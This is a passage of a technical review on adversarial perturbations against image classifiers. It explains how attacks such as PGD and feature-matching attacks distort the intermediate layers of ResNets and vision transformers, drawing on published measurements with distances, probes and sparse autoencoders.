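# Adversarial perturbations that distort the intermediate features of vision networks

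## Background: layers, features and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a neural network err without changing the content people see. Researchers usually judge a perturbation by its effect on the network's label, such as a change from "robin" to something else. But a vision network computes its label in many steps, and other systems often take the intermediate results, called features, as input. If an attack affects only the last step, retraining that step might repair the damage, but if it distorts the features, every system that reuses them is affected too.

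### From pixels to scores

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced several networks, including ResNet-50. ResNet-50 takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, and returns 1,000 scores, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its first layer slides 64 filters, each seven pixels square, across the image and records how strongly each filter matches at each position. Each filter's grid of responses is called a feature map and forms one channel of the layer's output. Later layers apply filters to the previous layer's maps. Over successive layers, the grids shrink and the number of channels grows.

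| Point in ResNet-50 | Grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| First group of blocks | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| Second group | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| Third group | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| Fourth group | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |
| Average pooling (penultimate layer) | 1 × 1 | 2,048 |
| Output scores | none | 1,000 |

The pooling step replaces each 7 × 7 map with its average. The 2,048 averages make up the penultimate layer, the last representation before the scores. A single matrix of weights then converts them into the 1,000 scores, also called logits, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For an image x, φ_k(x) stands for the activations at layer k, also called the intermediate representation or features. ResNets also have shortcut connections, in which each block computes a correction and adds it to its input, so the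 content of early layers has a direct path to later layers.

Feature maps at different depths respond to different patterns. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) projected the strongest activations in each map of an eight-layer network back to pixels. Second-layer maps responded to corners and to edges combined with colour, and third-layer maps to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer maps responded to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied poses. When they shifted, scaled or rotated images slightly, the first layer's features changed dramatically and the top layer's much less. The effect of these ordinary changes therefore shrank with depth in that network, whereas the effect of an adversarial change can grow from layer to layer.

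### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. ViT-B/16, the model that Sanghavi examined in *From Edges to Depth* (2026), makes 196 square patches from a 224×224-pixel image, represents each as 768 numbers, and passes the tokens through 12 blocks. In each block, self-attention lets each token use information from all the others. The blocks don't change the number or length of the tokens, so the features at any depth are 196 vectors of 768 numbers, plus one extra token that many models use to gather the information needed to predict the label.

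*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets. Some parts of even the lowest transformer layers drew on the whole image, whereas the early layers of a ResNet combine only neighbouring pixels. The transformers' early and late layers also resembled each other more than a ResNet's did, and their shortcut connections carried more of the signal. An attack tuned to a particular stage of a ResNet therefore has no exact counterpart in a transformer.

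Still, the broad order of features is similar. *LSA-PAST* (2026), a study of how models learn new combinations of objects and attributes, is one of several works that divide a 12-block transformer into early layers for colour and texture, middle layers that assemble parts into objects, and late layers for context across the scene.

 

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extracted features from every layer of three transformers and annotated 6,600 of them by hand. An early feature fired only for an L-shaped corner that lined up with the patch grid. A feature several layers later fired for the foreheads of many kinds of animals. People found features in the middle layers the hardest to interpret. Some of these represented things like the gap between two objects.

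Middle layers can also hold information that the last layer has mostly lost. Sanghavi tested this with linear probes, which are linear classifiers or regressors trained on one layer's activations to predict some property. A probe for whether a patch contains an object boundary reached an average precision of 0.833 at layer 5 but only 0.617 at layer 12, barely above the roughly 0.60 reached with a randomly weighted network. Probes for distance from the camera had an error of 0.875 metres at layer 8 and 0.99 metres at layer 12. Sanghavi concludes that depth information emerges two or three layers after boundary information, but the depth error at layer 5 matched the error at layer 8 to four decimal places, so the evidence for this lag is weaker than the evidence that information is lost by layer 12.

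That loss matters because classification is only one use of these networks. An encoder is a pretrained network whose features serve as input to other systems. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, depend on one. According to *Seeing Before Answering* (2026), these models typically take the features of a single late layer, commonly the penultimate one, and never use the encoder's label.

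### Perturbations, budgets and access

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the first adversarial examples for deep networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts that people could not distinguish some of the altered ImageNet pictures from the originals, and that the same altered picture often fooled networks with other architectures or training data. A perturbation is said to transfer when it fools a model other than the one the attacker computed it for.

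The altered image is x + δ, the original image plus a perturbation. The budget ε limits the size of δ, usually measured as the largest change to any one pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by about 3 percent of the full range. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet at these budgets. Some tests instead limit the overall length of δ, which allows large changes to a few pixels.

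An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs a label the attacker chose in advance. The same success rate therefore means less for an untargeted attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet because an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the label from German shepherd to Doberman.

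Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard names. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights. A grey-box attacker has part of this, perhaps only the architecture. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe outputs. This attacker can query the model many times, either to estimate its gradients or to try changes and keep those that do damage. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target model.

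### Projected gradient descent

The usual white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L(xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and x₀ is a random point within the budget around the original. The loss L increases as the network does worse on the correct label y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each pixel value increased. Unlike training, which uses gradients to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed, this method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels.

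Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the step size α. When each pixel has a separate cap, this is the steepest direction available. Proj then clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε, and in practice also any value outside the valid brightness range. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel starting at its original value can reach its limit in four steps. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label and steps down the loss instead of up. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

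Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so the choice of starting point made little difference. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Nothing in the update requires L to depend on the final scores. When it does, the method is an output attack. A feature attack keeps the same pixels and the same budget but defines L on φ_k, for example as the distance between the features of the altered image and those of the original, or as closeness to the features of some other picture. (Some researchers also say "feature-space attack" for edits to the latent code from which a generator produces an image, which is a different thing.)

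### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why tiny changes can have a large effect by considering a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the unit has 10,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 4/255. If an attacker raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε, every term increases, and the sum rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 1.57.

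If the sign of each change is random instead, the pixels move just as far, but the terms mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of inputs: 100 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 0.016. The matched perturbation's shift of 1.57 is a hundred times as large. If the unit were one of the output scores and the other scores stayed the same, a rise of 1.57 would multiply that class's odds against any other class by 4.8. The random change would typically move those odds by less than 2 percent.

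The advantage depends on the number of inputs. A filter in ResNet-50's first layer has only 147 inputs (seven by seven pixels in three colours), so the matched perturbation has about 12 times the effect of the random one. Real weights are also unequal and real networks are not linear throughout, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not predict how any given network will behave.

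### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. Its reliability depends on the attack, because a weak attack misses adversarial images that exist and makes the figure too high.

Adversarial training is the main way of raising it. At each training step, the developer perturbs the images to be as harmful as possible within the budget and then adjusts the weights to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation over the weights θ with a maximisation inside it:

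min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to approximate the inner maximum, the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 46 percent accuracy under the strongest attack tested, which was notable in 2017. The method tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes this as a common trade-off and reports accuracy on unaltered and attacked images side by side.

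Other defences have scored well because of gradient masking, which leaves the attacker with useless gradients although adversarial images still exist. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause it. Every label stays the same, but the probability of the top label comes so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found nearly this situation in one published defence, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective.

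Athalye and colleagues found gradient masking in seven of the nine defences they examined from a single 2018 conference. Adversarial training was among the exceptions. They broke six of the seven masked defences completely and one partially. They also listed signs of masking: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails on some images.

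The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence it tests. But attacks described as adaptive can still be too weak to expose a defence's flaws. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks. The new attacks used existing tools but added what the earlier tests had lacked, an objective fitted to each defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic procedure can supply such an objective.

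Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack, an automatic suite of four attacks, as a minimum test of robustness. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss unaffected by the scale of the scores. The third searches for the smallest successful change, and the fourth is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack nearly always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. It remains a standard test in 2026. However, all four attacks target the network's scores or decision, and robust accuracy depends only on labels, so neither the attacks nor the metric detects a perturbation that distorts φ_k without changing the label.

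## Measurements: what ordinary attacks do to the middle layers

An output attack directly targets only the final scores, but it must also change the activations in earlier layers, because the network computes the wrong label from them. The attack might overwrite the features of the original image, or it might leave them mostly intact and add something that changes the result of the last steps. Researchers have examined the activations of attacked networks in several ways, and their results seem at first to conflict.

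### How far the features move

The simplest approach is to compare a layer's activations before and after the attack. One measure is the cosine distance between the two activation vectors, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, measured it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

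The average distance in the penultimate layer of ResNet-152 varied with the objective used for PGD. Raising the cross-entropy loss on the label the network had originally predicted gave an average of 0.49. A margin objective, which tried to raise the best competing score above the score of that label, gave 0.37. Pushing the image towards the class the network had considered least likely gave 0.60.

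Those are large movements. The penultimate features of a ResNet are averages of non-negative activations, so the cosine distance between two images cannot exceed 1. A distance of 0.37 corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees and 0.60 to about 66 degrees, where the maximum is 90.

The distances depend heavily on the network. *Supplementary for FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu) lists them for five networks, and at this budget they range from 0.37 on ResNet-152 to 0.82 on PNASNet-Large. Raising the budget has less effect once it is already large. On ResNet-152, the distances were 0.23 to 0.40 with a budget of 4/255 and five steps, and 0.40 to 0.62 with 16/255 and twenty steps, barely more than with 8/255.

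The margin objective moved the features least in all five networks, probably because it only requires a class that already scored close to the original label to overtake it. An attack that targets a distant class has to move the features further. On ResNet-152 at 4/255, the top label after a margin attack had ranked fifth on average before it, and the original label fell only to about rank 22 out of 1,000.

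These tables list distances only for attacks. Without baseline distances for random noise of the same size and for two unrelated photographs, it is hard to say whether a distance of 0.49 means the features were damaged or replaced.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, did include random noise. For each layer of Inception-v3, a Google image classifier, they computed a relative error:

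E_k = ‖φ_k(x + δ) − φ_k(x)‖ / ‖φ_k(x)‖

The double bars mean the sum of absolute values. Dividing by the size of the clean activations makes layers of different scale comparable. Averaged over 30 images attacked with a budget of 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the error grew with depth and ended far above the error from Gaussian noise. The sample is small, but the gap was wide. The growth therefore depends on the direction of the perturbation, as expected from the calculation with a single linear unit.

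The amount of perturbation in an image's pixels is a poor guide to the amount that reaches the last layers. Liao and colleagues also trained a network to remove the perturbation from the pixels before classification. On attacked images at the same budget, this denoiser cut the average pixel difference from 0.0437 to 0.0164, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy did not improve (14.4 percent without the denoiser, 13.8 percent with it), even though the attacks had been prepared without knowledge of the denoiser. As the denoised images passed through the classifier, the remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer until the error at the top was close to that of the untreated attack.

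Pictures of single feature maps also suggest mounting damage. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows maps from the second group of blocks in a ResNet-50. On a clean photograph of a digital clock, a randomly chosen map was active mainly around meaningful content. After a PGD attack with a per-pixel limit of 16, the network classified the clock as a space heater, and the same map was also active across irrelevant parts of the image. Other examples showed the same pattern. Xie and colleagues argue that these spurious activations can overwhelm the real ones.

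"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" reports that the noise is easy to see but hard to quantify, because changing the architecture or training method shifts the scale of all the features and makes models hard to compare. The paper's pictures also include no comparison with random noise of equal size. And a feature map can gain activity in the background while still responding to the clock, which is a different kind of damage from losing that response.

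### What inverted features look like

Feature inversion uses an optimiser to adjust the pixels of a trial image until the network's activations at one layer match a recorded set. If the recorded activations came from an attacked image, the reconstruction should show what content they still encode.

Ganeshan and colleagues reconstructed images from the features of eight convolutional layers in VGG-16, an older 16-layer network, and of a late block in Inception-v3. In both networks, the images reconstructed from PGD-attacked features closely resembled those from clean features. The team concluded that attacks on the scores leave high-level information about the original picture in the deep layers.

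Taken alone, this is weaker evidence than it looks. The attacked photograph has exactly the recorded activations, so it solves the inversion problem perfectly, and people see the original content in it. Many other images fit nearly as well. The method chooses among them by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and boosting broad shapes over fine detail, which would tend to hide the fine patterns typical of adversarial perturbations.

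The comparison with a feature attack makes the result more convincing. Ganeshan and colleagues designed the Feature Disruptive Attack to disturb every layer. The attacked photograph again looked normal, but reconstructions from its features lost the original content, so the method can evidently detect a severe loss of content. However, it relies on visual judgement of a few examples and does not measure the loss.

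Two attacks can move the features by nearly the same distance but have very different effects on what those features encode. In the same comparison, the average penultimate-layer distance on Inception-v3 was 0.51 for PGD with the cross-entropy objective and 0.55 for the Feature Disruptive Attack. Yet the picture reconstructed from that network's features was still recognisable after PGD, but not after the Feature Disruptive Attack.

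### A small example of disagreement

An attack can move a layer's features a large cosine distance without changing a probe's output. Suppose a layer has three features, and a probe outputs "dog" if the first is larger than the second and "car" if the second is larger. An attack moves the features from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, √3). These vectors have lengths 1 and 2 and a dot product of 1, so their cosine similarity is 1/2 and their cosine distance is 0.5, about what Ganeshan and colleagues measured on ResNet-152. The probe still outputs "dog" by the same margin because it doesn't use the third feature.

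An attack can also flip the answer while hardly moving the feature vector. For example, if the clean features are (1, 0.95, 0), the first two values are nearly tied, and swapping them is enough to change the answer.

| Change in the features | Cosine distance | Relative error | Nonzero features | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, √3) | 0.5 | 1.73 | 1 to 2 | dog, unchanged |
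| (1, 0.95, 0) to (0.95, 1, 0) | 0.001 | 0.05 | 2 to 2 | dog to car |
| (1, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 to 1 | dog, unchanged |

The distance between clean and perturbed features counts changes in every direction equally, while a probe responds only to changes in the directions its weights pick out. Later layers may well depend on directions the probe ignores, so an attack can damage the layer without changing the probe's output. The original class may also still be readable from features that have moved a large distance, if most of that movement is in directions the probe ignores.

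### Reading the class layer by layer

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, directly tested what the middle layers still encode under attack. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, froze it, and trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to predict the ten classes. They then attacked the network's final output at 8/255, targeting a chosen wrong class each time, and ran the probes on the attacked images.

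Probe accuracy fell only slightly through most of the network, then collapsed in the last few layers. The probability that the probes assigned to the attacker's class stayed low until the very end. When the network labelled a picture of a dog "car", linear probes still detected dog-like features until shortly before the output.

This test used 128 attacks, so an accuracy near 80 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is too imprecise to resolve small differences between neighbouring layers, but the difference between the middle and the end of the network was much larger. The choice of classes is a more serious limit. CIFAR-10's ten categories are mostly very different from one another, so a middle layer could retain "dog" but lose the breed without this test detecting it.

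In a second experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probes directly. They computed perturbations to fool the probe at one layer, with 512 attacks per layer, then measured the accuracy of the probes at all the other layers. Accuracy dropped to zero at the targeted layer, but the damage was mostly local. Attacks on early layers left the middle and late probes largely correct, and attacks on middle layers did little damage to the early and late probes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a rough three-way split into early, middle and late layers.

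The zero matters for interpreting the first experiment, where the middle probes kept their accuracy under an output attack because the attacker had no reason to disturb them. A probe on a 14 × 14 grid with 1,024 channels takes in 200,704 numbers, and small coordinated changes to that many inputs can easily shift the output of a linear function. That experiment gives no evidence that the probes would withstand an attacker who targeted them, which is a problem for defences that rely on them.

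A layer can still carry information about the class when an attack completely fools its probe. If the probe at an early block's output is fooled but the final classifier still gets the image right, the class information must have passed through that block in a form the probe could not use, because everything the later layers receive comes through it. Similarly, under an output attack, the middle layers must already contain whatever produces the wrong label, although the probes do not detect it.

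These results also show that error does not always grow with depth. In this network, attacks strong enough to defeat an early probe mostly did not severely disrupt the later layers. Liao and colleagues observed growth in perturbations chosen for their effect on the output, but a perturbation chosen for its effect on an early probe can fade in later layers.

Earlier work seems to point the other way. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made ten attacked versions of each ImageNet validation image, 500,000 in total. Each attack worked on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and AlexNet at once and targeted one of the ten classes with the lowest predicted probability. For each unit in these networks, the team collected the 1 percent of real images and the 1 percent of attacked images that activated it most.

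One late unit in VGG-16 responded to the heads of birds in real photographs. In attacked images, it fired for various objects that the network misclassified as birds, and it failed to fire for actual birds altered to be classified as something else. Dong and colleagues found a general trend that the more specific the concept a unit seemed to represent, the more closely its strongest responses followed the attacker's class instead of the visible content.

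They also compared whole sets of features in the last convolutional layer. They divided an attacked image's average distance from real images of its original class by the usual distance between members of that class. The ratio averaged 1.07 on AlexNet, 1.26 on VGG-16 and 1.34 on ResNet-18, where 1 would mean that the attacked image was as far from the class's real images as they usually are from each other. They also divided the attacked image's distance from images of the target class by the usual distance between the two classes, and got 0.80, 0.73 and 0.76. The attacked features had moved away from their own class and roughly a quarter of the way towards the target class. The two ratios have different denominators, so they can't be used to tell which class the features ended up nearer to.

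Most of this fits the probe results. The bird unit and the distance ratios come from the end of the convolutional layers, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that the target class appears near the end of their network. Dong and colleagues required a larger change from the attack by targeting the least likely classes, and they penalised the perturbation's overall size without limiting the change to each pixel. Selecting the images that activate a unit most also selects the cases where the attack affected that unit most. Their results give good reason to doubt that late units detect objects reliably, but are much weaker evidence about the middle layers.

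### Counting active features

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes individual activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate them. It rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Researchers can compare the number of nonzero features in clean and attacked images.

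Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, measured this in ResNet18 with 100,000 images in each condition. They were testing an explanation of adversarial examples based on overlapping features, which predicts that an attack switches on many features at once. They compared PGD with the one-step fast gradient sign method.

| Part of ResNet18 | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
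|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1× |
| First group of blocks | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3× |
| Second group | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2× |
| Third group | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4× |
| Fourth group | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8× |

Under PGD the count rises modestly until the last group, where it nearly triples. A plotting error in the first version exaggerated the differences, and Gorton and Lewis corrected it in September 2025. The pattern fits the other evidence that most of the visible effect of an output attack appears in the late layers. It also qualifies the inversion result, because the late layers of an attacked network evidently contain much besides the original picture.

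The one-step attack makes the finding harder to interpret. It raised the count in the first two rows at least as much as PGD did, but barely changed the count in the last group. If one-step attacks changed many labels, the network can be fooled without many extra features appearing in the last group. If they changed few, the extra features may simply mark a successful attack. The counts can't show which is true without each attack's success rate. The paper also lists stage widths of 256 to 2,048 channels for its ResNet18, but those widths belong to ResNet-50.

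Even when all the details are clear, a count of active features doesn't show which features became active, how strongly, or whether the later layers use them. Part of the rise could also come from the autoencoder itself, because one fitted to ordinary activations may break an unfamiliar vector into many small pieces.

In an appendix to *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) checked for this kind of failure in CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-block transformer trained to match pictures with captions. They used publicly available autoencoders to turn each vector of 768 activations into 49,152 possible features. They tested 10,000 pairs of clean images and successfully attacked versions. The perturbations were limited to 0.02 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, about 5/255.

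In another test, the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations at one layer at a time, and the rest of the network ran as usual. This mostly failed to restore the correct labels, as it would have done if the autoencoder had discarded the attack as noise. Accuracy on attacked images rose from zero to only 1 or 2 percent at layers 2, 5 and 8, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 99 percent. At layer 11, the reconstruction corrected the labels of 11 percent of the attacked images but caused errors on 14 percent of the clean ones. The sparse features therefore preserve enough of the perturbation for the attack to work, even at layer 2, long before any of the class-based measures would be expected to detect much.

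Stevinson and colleagues also compared how many features were active in clean, attacked and randomly perturbed images, and how much the sets of active features overlapped. They present these comparisons as histograms and call the whole analysis preliminary, so there is no transformer figure to compare with the 2.8-fold increase in ResNet18.

Which features an attack activates may matter more than how many. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes an autoencoder inside the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B that is limited to 64 active features per token, out of 32,768. An attack can't raise the number above 64, but attacked images still activated recognisably different features from clean ones. Detection became stable only when the researchers tracked at least 128 features. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was almost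 the same for clean and attacked images, which is some evidence against the worry that attacked activations are too strange for it to represent.

This is indirect evidence about output attacks, because the perturbations were transfer attacks meant for vision-language models, and at least one of the methods explicitly aligns features. In the layer joining the vision encoder to the language model, the features that identified one attack were also poor at identifying others, but features from the first vision block generalized much better.

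### Layer-by-layer results on transformers

Most of the distance and probe measurements come from convolutional networks, but *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) followed 500 attacked images through ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. It tracked both the patch tokens and the extra token that the model uses to predict the label.

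In layers 0 to 2, clean and attacked features stayed very similar, with 80 to 100 percent of patch tokens at a cosine similarity above 0.8. They drifted apart gradually in layers 3 to 8. In layers 9 to 11, the extra token's similarity to the clean image fell sharply, while its similarity to the target image rose. As in the convolutional networks, the features changed little in the early layers, and most of the change came in the last ones.

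Part of that outline follows from the attack, however. Islam and colleagues adjusted the pixels until the final value of the extra token matched that of a different picture, so this was a feature attack on the last layer rather than an attack on the label. The objective required a steep change at the end, so the gradual drift in the middle, which it did not require, is more informative.

They also separated each block's own contribution from the running total that the shortcut connections pass along. The contributions diverged more than the total did, even in late layers, partly because the total still includes what the early, barely affected blocks added. A transformer's features will therefore look better preserved if a researcher measures the running total than if they measure each block's output before it is added.

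For output attacks, the closest transformer equivalent of the probe experiment is in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) read out the predicted class at every layer of ViT-B/16, but their "adversarial" images are blurred or randomly noisy rather than optimized to change the model's output.

The first layers can still matter despite their high similarity. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced only the patch-embedding layer of a standard CLIP model with one from an adversarially trained copy. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 0 to 55.0 percent on a set of object photographs.

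## Attacks aimed at chosen layers

In a feature attack, the attacker defines the objective on the activations of a chosen layer, and the predicted label changes as a result. One approach moves the activations towards a chosen pattern, usually the activations of another photograph. Another disrupts the existing pattern without aiming for a particular new one.

### Matching the features of another image

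The idea predates deep networks. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) recounts that Tatu and colleagues used adversarial noise to give any two images nearly identical descriptions under SIFT, a hand-designed method of describing image patches. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues did something similar with the layers of trained networks.

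Their attack starts from two photographs: a source, which people should still see at the end, and a guide, whose features the attacker wants to copy. For source x, guide g and chosen layer k, the problem is:

minimise over δ: ‖φ_k(x + δ) − φ_k(g)‖², with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The squared bars mean the sum of squared differences between the two sets of activations. The attacker runs the guide through the network once and records its activations at layer k. Then, starting from the source, the attacker computes the same layer's activations, their squared distance from the recorded ones, and the gradient, which is how that distance would change with each pixel value. The L-BFGS-B optimiser adjusts the pixels, using earlier gradients to estimate how the objective curves and keeping every pixel value within its bounds. The cycle then repeats, up to 500 times in some tests.

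This attack uses neither the layers after k nor any label. Sabour and colleagues worked mainly with CaffeNet, an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet, and targeted its layer FC7, a vector of 4,096 values directly before the class scores. They attacked 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs with a budget of 10/255. CaffeNet still output the guide's class in 95 percent of cases, and it never output the source's class. Five other networks, including GoogLeNet and two trained partly or wholly on photographs of scenes, output the guide's class in 97 to 100 percent of cases. About half of the altered images also fooled networks other than the one used to make them, though usually not into the guide's class.

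A larger test at FC7 used more than 20,000 pairs. Sabour and colleagues divided the feature distance between the attacked image and the guide by the original distance between the source and the guide. A ratio of 1 would mean no progress, and 0 would mean a perfect copy of the guide's features. Even with a budget of 5/255, the attack got the ratio below 0.8 in 99.9 percent of pairs. The pairs used only 20 source images, each combined with many guides, so the test shows that the attack works with almost any guide but provides much less evidence about how sources differ.

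The average ratios below come from a comparison of the trained CaffeNet with copies that had random weights.

| Layer and weights | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 20/255 | 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolution, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| FC7, trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| FC7, random orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| FC7, ordinary random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

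At 10/255, the attack cut the distance between the image's FC7 features and the guide's to about 12 percent of its starting value. By the triangle inequality, the attacked features must then be at least about 88 percent of that starting distance from the source's, so the attack replaced the source's features at this layer almost entirely. Only 8 percent of the attacked images stayed closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other.

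Early layers were harder to attack. At the second convolution, a budget of 10/255 closed only a third of the gap. Images reconstructed from the features fit this pattern. When the attack targeted the third convolution, the image reconstructed from that layer mixed the source and guide. In general, reconstructions from lower layers looked more like the source and those from higher layers more like the guide, and the change began around the targeted layer.

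The number of activations may explain part of the difference. An attacker can adjust the 154,587 pixel values of a CaffeNet input, which is about 38 for each of the 4,096 activations to be matched at FC7. The second convolution has 186,624 activations, more than the number of pixel values. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the normalisation layer after the second convolution has less than a quarter as many activations, and the attack got almost no closer to the guide there.

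### How natural the copied features look

An attack could bring an image's features close to those of a guide image and still leave them unusual, for example by adding a small pattern that no photograph produces. Sabour and colleagues checked for such anomalies in several ways.

After the attack, an image's three nearest ImageNet neighbours in feature space, leaving out the guide itself, were often the same as the guide's own three nearest neighbours. On CaffeNet, all three matched in 71 percent of 100 pairs, and at least two matched in 95 percent. On GoogLeNet, the figures were 87 and 100 percent.

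Next they modelled the region around each guide. They took the guide's 20 nearest natural neighbours, picked 15 at random and fitted a Gaussian distribution to them. This distribution is broad along the few directions in which the neighbours mainly differ and narrow in all the others, so features pushed in an unnatural direction should have a low probability. They centred the distribution on the guide and compared the probability of the attacked image's features with those of the five remaining neighbours and ten more distant ones. The attacked features fitted the model well at both FC7 and the last pooling layer, whether the guide came from the training or validation images.

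The Gaussian might describe the region badly, so they added a measure based only on angles:

Ω(z, g) = average over i of the cosine of the angle between (xᵢ − z) and (xᵢ − g)

Here g denotes the guide's features, z is the point under test, and the xᵢ are the 15 reference neighbours. The members of a cluster all lie in roughly the same direction from a point far outside it, but they surround a point inside it. Ω equals 1 if the neighbours lie in the same directions from z as from g. The results closely resembled those from the Gaussian.

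These tests are partly circular, since the attack minimises the distance to the guide's features and an exact copy of those features would pass all of them. They still show that the remaining gap does not point in an obviously unnatural direction. That outcome was not guaranteed, since the results fitted the Gaussian less well when Sabour and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a single fast gradient step towards the guide's features.

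The tests also examine only one layer at a time. An ordinary photograph should not have early features that resemble a car and late features that resemble a dog. A detector that compared layers might detect an attack that caused this mismatch, even if every layer looked normal on its own.

### Why matching works, and where it failed

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too linearly, and Sabour and colleagues checked whether that accounts for feature matching. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image:

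φ_k(x + δ) ≈ φ_k(x) + Jδ

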